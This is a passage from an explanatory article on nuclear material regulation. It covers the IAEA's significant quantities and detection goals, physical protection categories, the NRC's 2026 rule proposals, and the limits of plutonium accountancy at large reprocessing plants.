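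The specialists have the stronger argument about complete accidents, because a probability calculated by multiplying failure rates is only as reliable as the list of failures behind it. Rough failure rates are still useful for narrower decisions, such as how often to test an alarm, where an error of a factor of two or three would not change the answer much. The NRC's rules combine the two approaches, requiring subcriticality and also requiring that accidents be "highly unlikely." The staff noted that "unlikely" in the double contingency principle does not mean the same as it does elsewhere in Part 70.

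### Proposed changes in 2026

The NRC published a proposed revision of Part 70, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, on 24 June 2026. *Executive Order 14300* (2026), the agency's slides for a public meeting in July, describes the aim as more flexibility for companies and approaches tailored to risk. The revision would loosen the process for analysing hazards at plants. Power Magazine reported that it would also let a plant seek relief from the rules on criticality alarms if it can show that the laws of physics make criticality not credible. The alarm provision fits McLaughlin's complaint about controls on material that cannot go critical.

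The slides list no change to the approved margin or to the duty to keep processes subcritical. The double contingency requirement is less settled, because it is one of the baseline design criteria, on which the NRC specifically asked for comments. The comment period closed on 10 August, and the agency expected to publish the final rule on 18 December 2026.

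## How the IAEA set its significant quantities, 1967 to 1980

Safeguards are meant to detect losses such as plutonium going missing from a plant's stores, which can happen even when every vessel stays within its criticality limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's governing board approved a model text for these inspection agreements by the end of 1970, and a corrected version from 1972 is now in use. It defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection.

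The text does not define how much material is significant or how soon detection must occur to be timely. Diplomats could sign it without settling either question, but inspectors needed numbers to decide how often to visit a plant.

It was feasible to count nuclear material in kilograms. In a booklet on the history and limits of safeguards, the IAEA (1983) explained that nuclear materials are easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike poison gases, bacteria or conventional explosives. In the early years they were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so inspectors could track them almost from the start. The agency made its first inspection under its own system in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

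### Provisional numbers from an advisory group

The quantities are usually traced to a 1967 report to the United Nations, in which a group of experts described the effects of nuclear weapons and what acquiring them would involve for a state. The report predates the model agreement, so its estimates about weapons still had to be turned into goals for inspectors.

The job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group spent several years on it and decided that four things needed numbers: the quantity of material, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm, meaning a finding of diversion when none has occurred.

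SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The IAEA printed the quantities in its first safeguards glossary in 1980, and they have not changed since.

### The American cable of October 1977

A confidential NRC staff paper from February 1978, made public only recently, shows some of the thinking at the time. It reproduces a State Department cable to American embassies in Europe and Tokyo, with the staff's objections attached. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote about the paper in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) because it bears on new reactors that would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

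Shea and Smith (1978) explained how the cable came about in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*. During 1977 an informal group of officials was working out an American position for Carl Bennett, the US representative on SAGSI. The group aimed to finish by SAGSI's meeting on 28 September but missed that date. The State Department sent the cable on 23 October without the NRC's clearance, two days before talks in Europe on European safeguards.

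The officials proposed that the IAEA should be able to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 or 25 kg of uranium-235 in more enriched uranium, anywhere in a state over a year. They proposed 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, or alternatively 100 kg, and 20 tonnes for thorium. The IAEA uses these values today, except for the 100 kg alternative.

Most of the figures came from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Shea and Smith told the NRC's commissioners that nobody had done a formal study to arrive at them or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another. They were describing the American proposals, and SAGSI may have had better grounds for its own. But the officials had been advising Bennett throughout, and the two sets of quantities are so alike that they probably share an origin. SAGSI's quantities may therefore not rest on a detailed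 calculation either.

One of the values clearly came from an existing safeguards rule rather than from weapons physics. The officials capped the total weight of less enriched uranium at 20 tonnes because a state could already have that much depleted uranium exempted from safeguards. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235, and its significant quantity is still 20 tonnes.

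The officials also wanted to divide the two classes of uranium at 10 percent enrichment. They were willing to accept 20 percent but understood that the IAEA had "practical problems" with making distinctions there, perhaps because so much research reactor fuel was enriched to almost exactly 20 percent. The NRC staff replied that the cable gave no reason to depart from the 20 percent used in American domestic rules, and that the United States should argue for that figure.

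The IAEA set the threshold at 20 percent, which greatly loosened the detection goal for uranium enriched to just below that level. At 15 percent enrichment, a goal of 25 kg of uranium-235 would have meant detecting the loss of 167 kg of uranium. Under the present table, the goal is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 500 kg of uranium, and inspectors have much longer to detect the loss.

The NRC staff thought the 75 kg goal for low-enriched uranium looked disproportionately small, since they believed nobody could use the material directly in an explosive in any quantity. They wrote that either this goal was too low or the one for highly enriched uranium was too high, but they did not suggest a replacement for either.

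### What the definition covers

These are the values in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The last column converts some of them into the total weight of material an inspector would be looking for:

| Material | Class | Significant quantity | Example of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (under 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 | 8 kg if pure |
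| HEU (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 125 kg at 20 percent |
| LEU (under 20 percent) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,500 kg at 5 percent |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The tonnages for natural and depleted uranium are alternatives to the 75 kg. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reproduces the table with uranium-233 in the two rows where the IAEA has uranium-235.

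A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is more than the finished parts would contain because it includes material unavoidably lost in converting the material to metal and manufacturing the parts. It also differs from a critical mass. The significant quantity for uranium-235 is 25 kg, which falls between the critical masses of a bare metal sphere and one surrounded by water.

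The quantities also depend on who is supposed to be doing the work. Thomas Shea, in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, written in 1999 when he was a senior IAEA official, called 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 adequate for a state's first weapon. He gave two reasons for the size of the figures: losses in processing, and the conservative design a state would need if it had no nuclear tests to learn from. An amount judged adequate for a cautious beginner is not the least that anyone could use, and Moore objects to the common habit of calling it the minimum. (Some critics think the values far too high.)

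A significant quantity is not an amount that a state may divert. Under the comprehensive agreements, a state diverts material when it removes any amount from peaceful activities for a weapon or for unknown purposes. In 1978, the NRC staff warned that publishing a goal might suggest that smaller thefts were of no concern, and asked the other agencies to make clear that nobody should treat the goals as tolerable losses.

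For the same reason, a state that exceeds a significant quantity, for example by acquiring a ninth kilogram of plutonium, triggers no automatic response as long as it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use.

### Direct use and indirect use

The two classes differ in whether a state would still have to enrich the material or irradiate it in a reactor. Used reactor fuel is direct-use material because it contains plutonium, but the plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a state would have to separate it chemically in a reprocessing plant. Thomas Shea defined direct-use material as needing neither enrichment nor reprocessing, which would seem to exclude used fuel. In practice, the IAEA puts the plutonium in used fuel in a separate category within the direct-use class, "irradiated" direct-use material, which has a longer time limit.

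Inspectors watch indirect-use material as well as direct-use material because the system is meant to alert other governments before a state has its first weapon. A state that starts from natural or low-enriched uranium has to go through more steps to make one, and each step is another chance to detect the effort.

### One month, three months and one year

The IAEA based its time goals on estimates of the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components. The estimates assume that the state already has the facilities, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested every part of the device except the nuclear material. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

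Cochran quotes the detection goals from the glossary in force in 2005. Set beside the conversion times, which are the same in the 2022 edition, they look like this:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
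| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

For used fuel and indirect-use material, the IAEA's timeliness goal equals the upper end of its estimated conversion time. The one-month goal for fresh direct-use material is longer than even the upper estimate. By the IAEA's figures, a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the month ended.

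Cochran found this puzzling, since the glossary also states that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. The one-month goal looks like a compromise between what the estimates called for and what governments would allow. In the 1977 cable, the American officials had asked for surveillance that could detect the removal of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one week. The NRC staff doubted that the IAEA could do this under the existing agreements. The cable also required that no unreported material enter or leave certain plants. The staff thought inspectors would have to watch the buildings continuously and search people and packages at the exits to meet this requirement. No agreement gave the IAEA such powers.

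Cochran's larger complaint was that even meeting the goal perfectly would leave too little time for diplomacy. The staff must report to the IAEA's board, which must then go to the UN Security Council, and he thought a week or a month was too short for that, let alone for pressure on the state to take effect. His argument is sound for plutonium and HEU in storage, but tightening the goals would not solve the problem, because the time available depends on the material. It is a better argument for keeping such stocks small than for inspecting them more often.

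### How the numbers set the inspectors' work

The IAEA's inspection goal for each plant combines the quantity and the time limit. Inspectors must be able to conclude that the state has not diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually about a year, including by taking a little at a time. They must also check for sudden removals, and the time goals determine how often they do so.

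No inspection gives certainty, so the goals also need probabilities. In the cable, the American officials asked for a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting the loss of a goal quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a 90 percent chance for less enriched uranium and thorium, and a false alarm rate of 1 to 5 percent. Making an alarm more sensitive raises the chance of detecting a diversion, but also the chance of wrongly accusing a state.

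Suppose a plant's measurement errors over a year follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must disregard any apparent loss smaller than 1.645σ. To detect a real loss 95 percent of the time, the loss must exceed that alarm level by another 1.645σ:

smallest loss reliably detected = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29σ

For that loss to be at most 8 kg of plutonium, σ can be no more than 2.4 kg. With 99 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, the multiplier rises to 4.65 and σ must be below 1.7 kg. The limit on σ is the same for a plant of any size, so it is harder to meet as throughput rises. The NRC staff warned that some combinations in the cable might be "virtually impossible". They also doubted that any country with a reprocessing plant handling 100 tonnes of fuel a year or more could meet the plutonium goal.

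Where material sits in separate containers, inspectors can measure a random sample. Take a store of 200 identical cans holding 1 kg of plutonium each, from which a state has emptied eight. The number of cans inspectors must measure to have a given chance of finding at least one of the empty ones is:

| Amount missing | Chance of detection | Cans to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 90 percent | 50 |
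| 8 kg | 95 percent | 62 |
| 4 kg | 90 percent | 87 |

In this example, halving the significant quantity increases the work of each inspection by about three-quarters. Moore estimates that lowering the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would also require inspections about twice as often.

Small plants raised a different difficulty in 1977, because a plant that holds only 10 kg of plutonium could lose most of it without losing 8 kg. The American officials therefore proposed a second ceiling for each facility, equal to 10 percent of what it held or processed in a year, with the lower of the two figures as the goal. They also floated a formula that would blend the two:

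goal = 1 / (1/8 + 1/P)

where P is 10 percent of the plant's plutonium, in kilograms. For a plant with 40 kg, P is 4 kg and the goal is 2.7 kg. For one with 800 kg, P is 80 kg and the goal is 7.3 kg. The NRC staff saw no need for a separate facility goal. The present glossary deals with the problem by judgement, allowing inspectors to treat a sudden removal below a significant quantity as an abrupt diversion if it is a large fraction of the declared inventory.

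The IAEA has also come to use judgement in its inspection plans for whole countries. Between 1988 and 1995 it wrote standard criteria that fixed the inspections for each type of plant. These assumed that any state might have hidden facilities to convert the material it diverted. Since the early 2000s the IAEA has increasingly drawn up a separate plan for each state. If it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may set longer detection times for that state, but the significant quantity is the same for all states.

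Cochran noted that tight resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied, and Thomas Shea wrote in 1999 that the agency's budget had not grown in more than ten years. Any member state that proposes a lower significant quantity is therefore also proposing higher spending, which Moore thinks is why the subject is so politically charged.

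## Physical protection categories for nuclear material, 1960s to 2026

The IAEA's significant quantities define the size of loss that inspectors look for, and its timeliness goals allow them a month or more to detect it. Neither prevents a gang from breaking into a store and stealing material. Inspection also works partly by deterrence, because a state that diverts its own material risks exposure and a response from other governments. This deterrent does not apply to a terrorist group, which has no treaty to break or trade to lose. Theft therefore has to be prevented, and only the state that holds the material has the police and laws to do that.

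### From American rules to a treaty

American regulators began setting quantity limits for physical protection in the late 1960s, after the Atomic Energy Commission's 1966 security study. By then, private firms were handling highly enriched uranium (HEU) in bulk, as at Wood River Junction. Firms had to know when they were required to guard their material, so the rules had to specify amounts in kilograms.

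The IAEA followed in 1975 with recommendations to its member states, and revised them in 1977 and several times afterwards. In the preface to the second revision, the IAEA said that it wanted to treat sabotage of nuclear plants as seriously as theft, and that several states wanted the table of categories reviewed as soon as possible.

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), which opened for signature on 3 March 1980, turned the categories from non-binding recommendations into a treaty obligation, but at first only for material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend the obligation to nuclear plants and to material used and stored domestically. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), that change did not take effect until 8 May 2016.

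The convention still covers only civilian material. In *Improving the security of all nuclear materials*, Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues (2016) estimate that about 17 percent of the world's weapons-usable material is civilian. The rest is in warheads, naval fuel and other military stocks, for which they found no comparable international security guidelines.

### The convention's table

The NRC reproduces these quantities for unirradiated material in its export rules:

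| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10 to under 20 percent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
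| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but under 10 percent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The figures for uranium-235 count only that isotope, so 10 kg in the 10 to 20 percent band is contained in more than 50 kg of uranium. Used fuel made from natural or low-enriched uranium goes in Category II. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium and amounts too small for Category III need only prudent management.

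NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reprints the convention's rules for storage during international transport. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the state must also vet anyone who enters, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. Category I shipments also need escorts who watch them constantly and can contact a response force, according to the copy of the convention published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Even natural uranium requires advance notice for shipments above 500 kg.

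### Why Category I starts so low

The Category I thresholds for plutonium and uranium-233 are a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities, and the threshold for uranium-235 in HEU is a fifth. Neither the convention nor the American rules explain how the thresholds were derived, but much of the gap exists because the two sets of numbers serve different purposes.

A significant quantity applies to losses across a whole country over a year, while a guarding threshold applies to each site separately. If Category I began at 8 kg of plutonium, three laboratories with 7 kg each would not require the strictest guarding, and thefts from any two would yield 14 kg. With the threshold at 2 kg, all three are in Category I, and a group would have to rob at least five stores below the threshold to collect 8 kg. The NRC relied partly on similar reasoning when it exempted small sealed plutonium sources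 in 1979.

Caution also costs less in physical protection than in safeguards. A lower significant quantity means more inspections in every country with safeguarded material, paid for from one tight budget. A lower guarding threshold mostly affects the few sites whose stocks lie between the old figure and the new one. Officials could therefore leave more room for error in the guarding threshold about what thieves might manage with a small amount. A Category I amount is not necessarily enough for a weapon.

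### Adding materials together

A store might hold 3 kg of uranium-235 in HEU and 1 kg of plutonium. In the convention's table each lot belongs in Category II, and the table has no rule for adding them. American regulators do have one, which they call the formula quantity. As NRC's *Formula quantity* defines it, material belongs in Category I if the following sum reaches 5,000 grams:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

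The store comes to 3,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,500 grams, so it needs Category I protection. The factor of 2.5 is the 5 kg uranium threshold divided by the 2 kg plutonium threshold. Equivalently, the uranium is at 60 percent of its threshold and the plutonium is at 50 percent, which adds up to 110 percent.

The formula counts uranium-235 only in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. If the same 3 kg were in uranium enriched to 19 percent, it would add nothing, and the store's total would be 2,500 grams.

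### Grading how usable the material is

The convention and the NRC sort material by type, enrichment and amount. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the American weapons laboratories, also considers its form. DOE's 2011 order on nuclear material control, Order 474.2, has five "attractiveness" levels, meaning grades of how readily someone could use the material in a weapon:

| Level | Typical material | Category I, plutonium | Category I, uranium-235 in HEU |
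|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete weapons | Any amount | Any amount |
| B | Metal and other pure products | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| C | Oxides and other high-grade compounds | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| D | Weak solutions and low-grade residues | Never | Never |
| E | Very dilute or highly radioactive material, uranium under 20 percent | Never | Never |

The thresholds at level B match the convention's. Those at level C are three or four times higher and not far below the significant quantities. Three kilograms of plutonium is in Category I as metal, Category II as oxide and Category III as low-grade residue, but under the convention all three forms are in Category I.

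The main argument for DOE's approach is that diluted material is harder to steal and use. If 2 kg of plutonium is spread evenly through a mixture at one part in a thousand, a thief has to remove two tonnes of it and then extract the plutonium. Guarding that mixture as heavily as 2 kg of metal takes guards away from places where a theft would matter more. The argument against is that thieves who get away may have plenty of time to reverse chemical dilution, so the lower category is safe only if the police recover the material quickly. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 is different because reversing it requires enrichment. The convention does account for this kind of dilution, through its enrichment bands.

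DOE's scheme is also harder to run because staff must track the material's form as well as its weight. Ordinary work, such as dissolving metal or turning a solution into oxide, changes the material's attractiveness. Under the convention's table, staff only need to know what material they have and how much.

Radiation gives weaker protection than the categories suggest. The convention treats reactor-irradiated material as unirradiated if its unshielded dose rate at one metre is no more than 1 gray (100 rad) an hour. Above that level, it allows some material a lower category, on the assumption that radiation deters thieves. But at the threshold, someone a metre away would take over four hours to receive 461 rem, the highest dose in the 1958 Y-12 accident. The worker who received that dose survived the immediate effects. Used fuel also becomes less radioactive with age, so it can lose this protection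 in storage.

Protection requirements also change abruptly at the boundaries between categories. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium enriched to exactly 20 percent contains 5 kg of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I. A tonne enriched to 19.75 percent contains 197.5 kg, almost forty times as much, but belongs in Category II. This matters for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to more than 5 but less than 20 percent. Some new reactors would use HALEU, and some specialists want large amounts of the more enriched kind placed in Category I.

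Any table with bands has cutoffs, and a sliding scale would be awkward because protections such as fences can't be scaled gradually. Grading by form adds more cutoffs, such as the one between a high-grade solution and a weak one. The 20 percent enrichment step is unusual because increasing the quantity of uranium never moves it across that step. Adding a row or column of thresholds to the table could fix that.

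### The NRC's stalled revision, 2006 to 2021

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tightened security by issuing orders to individual licensees. The agency prefers to turn such orders into general rules, and its commissioners approved plans to do so in 2006. In 2010 they partly approved a more ambitious staff request for new categories that took account of the material's attractiveness.

NRC staff published a draft technical case in June 2014 and a final one in April 2015, announced in *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (NRC, 2015). According to *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* (Harris and Rivers, 2016), the NRC had last updated its rules for guarding this material more than 30 years earlier. The new rule would give the same material equivalent protection at any kind of facility.

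In April 2016 the commissioners suspended the work to consult other agencies. They restarted it in August 2018 but dropped the new categories and planned only to write the existing orders into the rules. Some of the orders were too sensitive to publish, however, so companies would have had to follow both public rules and separate orders. A draft notice from 2019, NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, estimated that the rulemaking's costs would exceed its benefits by $770,000 and proposed ending it. The staff reasoned that the orders had already delivered the security improvements.

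That calculation applied to the narrow rule, so it is no evidence that new categories would have cost too much. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers* dates the commissioners' decision on the staff's proposal to 4 August 2021. The NRC still defines Category I without grading material by form.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 proposal

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* lists deadlines of nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, which would be November 2026. Nuclear News reported in *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) that the NRC cited the order when it dropped three older proposals on securing spent fuel and a waste repository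 in February 2026.

The NRC published its main security proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, on 26 June 2026. The proposal would change what holders of nuclear material must do, most of all in Category II, but its explanation describes no change to the quantities that separate the categories.

The NRC's security rules for Category II material date from 1979 and do not address weaknesses that later studies found. After 2001 the NRC issued security orders to fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but there were no Category II fuel plants. The only facilities licensed for Category II quantities were non-power reactors, which the NRC dealt with by letter. Companies that want to make or use large amounts of HALEU enriched to 10 percent or more would fall into Category II.

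The proposal would require "prompt" detection of an attempted theft of Category II material, where the present rules require "early" detection. Licensees would also have to delay any bulk theft, study their sites' weaknesses and use more than one layer of defence. They would have more freedom in how they meet these requirements, and the commissioners could add or remove measures at each facility. Sites that comply with the present rules would not have to change. For Category I, the proposal would cut security exercises from four a year to at most three.

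The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers power reactors and drug testing, would save industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) criticized most of it. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman called the package a way to save reactor owners money on guards. But UCS welcomed the stronger protection for HALEU as a "bright spot". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported the flexible approach in a comment that McGuire announced.

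The goals for Category II look stricter on paper, but the proposal replaces many fixed requirements with goals, so their strictness in practice will depend on the plans the NRC accepts. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 in HALEU enriched to 10 percent or more would still be a fixed threshold for putting a site into Category II, but the protection required would depend more on judgement about the individual site.

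Public comment closed on 27 July. In October 2026 ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a rule on test data as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The security rule would also change those regulations, so it was presumably still a proposal.

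## Whether significant quantities are low enough, and whether plants can measure them

The strictest guarding rules for plutonium start at 2 kg, but IAEA inspectors plan to detect a loss of 8 kg. Critics publicly called the 8 kg figure too high in the summer of 1994, after German authorities seized several lots of nuclear material apparently smuggled from Russia. Some also doubted that inspectors could detect a loss of 8 kg from a large plant.

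### The call for an eightfold cut

In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to reduce its significant quantities for direct-use material. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, made the case for these values:

| Material | IAEA value | NRDC proposal |
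|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 25 kg | 3 kg |

Cochran and Paine's main argument was that the IAEA should set significant quantities on the assumption that advanced technology is available everywhere. The IAEA had based its values on a state making its first weapon, and treated smaller amounts as a special case that only the established nuclear powers could manage. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known how to use much less since the early 1950s, and that much of the relevant knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also cover countries such as Japan and Germany, which have highly developed nuclear industries.

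They also thought the values should be well below the amount a weapon needs, because a state could take material from more than one place. The same reasoning supports the low thresholds for guarding material. They objected to the IAEA's allowance for material lost in manufacturing, since a state could recover much of it.

Cochran and Paine also worried about public understanding. Newspapers were using figures close to the IAEA's to describe the seized material as a small fraction of what a bomb requires.

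Press reports from August 1994 say the US Department of Energy (DOE) had recently lowered its estimate of the plutonium needed for a small weapon to 4 kg. According to Moore, DOE's equivalent of the significant quantity is also 4 kg, and differs from the IAEA's 8 kg because DOE makes different assumptions about the adversary. This is good evidence that 8 kg is not the only defensible figure, but weaker evidence for 1 kg.

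### The replies

The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, quickly conceded to the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. But he said, "We are in the hands of our member states", which set the benchmarks. About 200 inspectors then covered some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, for $68 million a year. Kyd thought lower values could easily double that cost.

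B. Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, formally answered in September in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the values but had never found enough reason to change them once it considered costs and the availability of weapons technology as well as mass. Pellaud also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size, including one below 8 kg.

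Outside experts disagreed. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the American government on nuclear arms, wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kg, and perhaps somewhat further. J. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos theorist who had warned Congress about 10 percent uranium, firmly opposed a lower standard. He doubted that terrorists could do what sophisticated designers could, and called announcing a lower figure a "self-deluding mistake". But IAEA safeguards exist to detect diversion by states, so his doubt about terrorists is not an answer to the NRDC's point about Japan or Germany.

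An official of BNFL Inc., the American arm of a British reprocessing company, saw a hidden plan to shut down the industry. She said that plants would have to refit all their equipment to measure smaller amounts, and that nobody would pay for it. Cochran openly disliked commercial plutonium, but he argued that if countries insisted on using it, they should at least have safeguards based on hard facts.

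Moore raised the same objection in December 2025, when he estimated the extra inspections that a lower plutonium value would require from the IAEA, which he considers chronically underfunded. He does not take this as proof that 8 kg is right. He writes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon without the IAEA detecting it, the system arguably has a "hole", which governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

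It is reasonable for the IAEA to choose a planning goal it can afford, but its budget doesn't change how much material a weapon needs. Much of the dispute arises because people use the same number for both.

Moore also cites a 2016 article by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the IAEA's values across materials and with the categories that national regulators use. They found that some materials may be under-regulated while others face disproportionately tight accounting. The NRC staff had complained in 1978 that the 75 kg value for low-enriched uranium was too strict in this way. If Goddard and colleagues are right, dividing the direct-use values by eight would leave some of the imbalance. A better revision might raise some values and lower others, so that savings from the first offset part of the cost of the second.

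### Balancing the books

In a store of sealed cans, inspectors can count the cans and measure a sample. A reprocessing plant is much harder to check. Its operators dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, which moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and usually leaves as powder. Inspectors there rely on material balance accounting, which Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, liken to an audit. The result is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

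MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,950 kg. Its books then show 350 kg. If staff stop the plant, clean it out and measure only 338 kg, the MUF is 12 kg.

Nobody can tell from that figure where the 12 kg went. It may be stuck inside the equipment (operators call this holdup) or lie in scrap that is hard to measure. Somebody may have taken it, or it may never have existed because someone overestimated the receipts. A MUF of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing, since a measurement error can cancel out a real loss.

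Measuring more often reduces only some of the error. Suppose a plant measures 400 batches a year, each with a random error of 1 percent. The errors partly cancel, and the error in the yearly total is about 1 percent divided by the square root of 400, or 0.05 percent. But if the measuring tank reads 1 percent high, every measurement and the yearly total will be 1 percent too high.

Errors of this second kind are easy to build into a plant by accident. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, engineers fitted sheaths around the tubes that measure the liquid level in the main input tank. During tests before start-up, air bubbles collected under the sheaths and caused false pressure readings. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

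### Eight kilograms in eight thousand

Rokkasho is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so it contains about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Cochran put a reprocessing plant's usual accounting discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium it processes. At Rokkasho, that would be 40 to 80 kg a year, or 5 to 10 significant quantities. Johnson (2009), who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, reached the same upper figure of 80 kg for this example in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*.

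At the same percentage, a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes a year would have a discrepancy of only 4 to 8 kg, but the significant quantity is the same for a plant of any size.

By the rule for setting alarms, the smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.29 times the standard deviation of the measurement error. For a standard deviation of 40 or 80 kg, the results are:

| Measurement error | Loss detected 95 percent of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Chance of detecting 1 kg |
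|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg (0.5 percent) | 132 kg | 7 percent | 5 percent |
| 80 kg (1 percent) | 263 kg | 6 percent | 5 percent |

The alarm would go off 5 percent of the time with nothing missing, and a loss of 8 kg would make the yearly balance only slightly more likely to trigger it. Pellaud was right that the chance of detection never falls to zero, but at a plant of this size it is too small to be very reassuring.

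Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg as the detectable loss for an 800-tonne plant with a 1 percent error, presumably because the calculation assumes slightly less plutonium in the fuel. That is more than 30 significant quantities. They report that the IAEA acknowledged it could not meet its detection goal at such plants and adopted a looser goal, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could achieve.

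More frequent balances would make a sudden loss easier to detect. Spread over 50 weeks, 8,000 kg is 160 kg a week, and a 1 percent measurement error on that is 1.6 kg, well below a loss of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the cleaning, so weekly inventories would leave no time to operate the plant. Engineers therefore developed near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the stock while the plant runs. These estimates are less accurate than a full inventory, and a slow loss can still be mistaken for measurement errors that are all in the same direction.

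An accident in England tested such a system. In 2001 the operator of THORP, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield, and others had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe later began leaking inside the plant, and by the time staff found the leak in 2005, the escaped solution contained about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The accounting system gave the first sign of the leak, before any of the safety detectors, several of which were not working. But that sign came about eight months after the leak began, far longer than the goal of one month.

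### The record at Tokai

Three discrepancies arose at Tokai, Japan's older centre for reprocessing and plutonium fuel. Kuperman and colleagues collect all three cases, with figures that show how each became so hard to settle.

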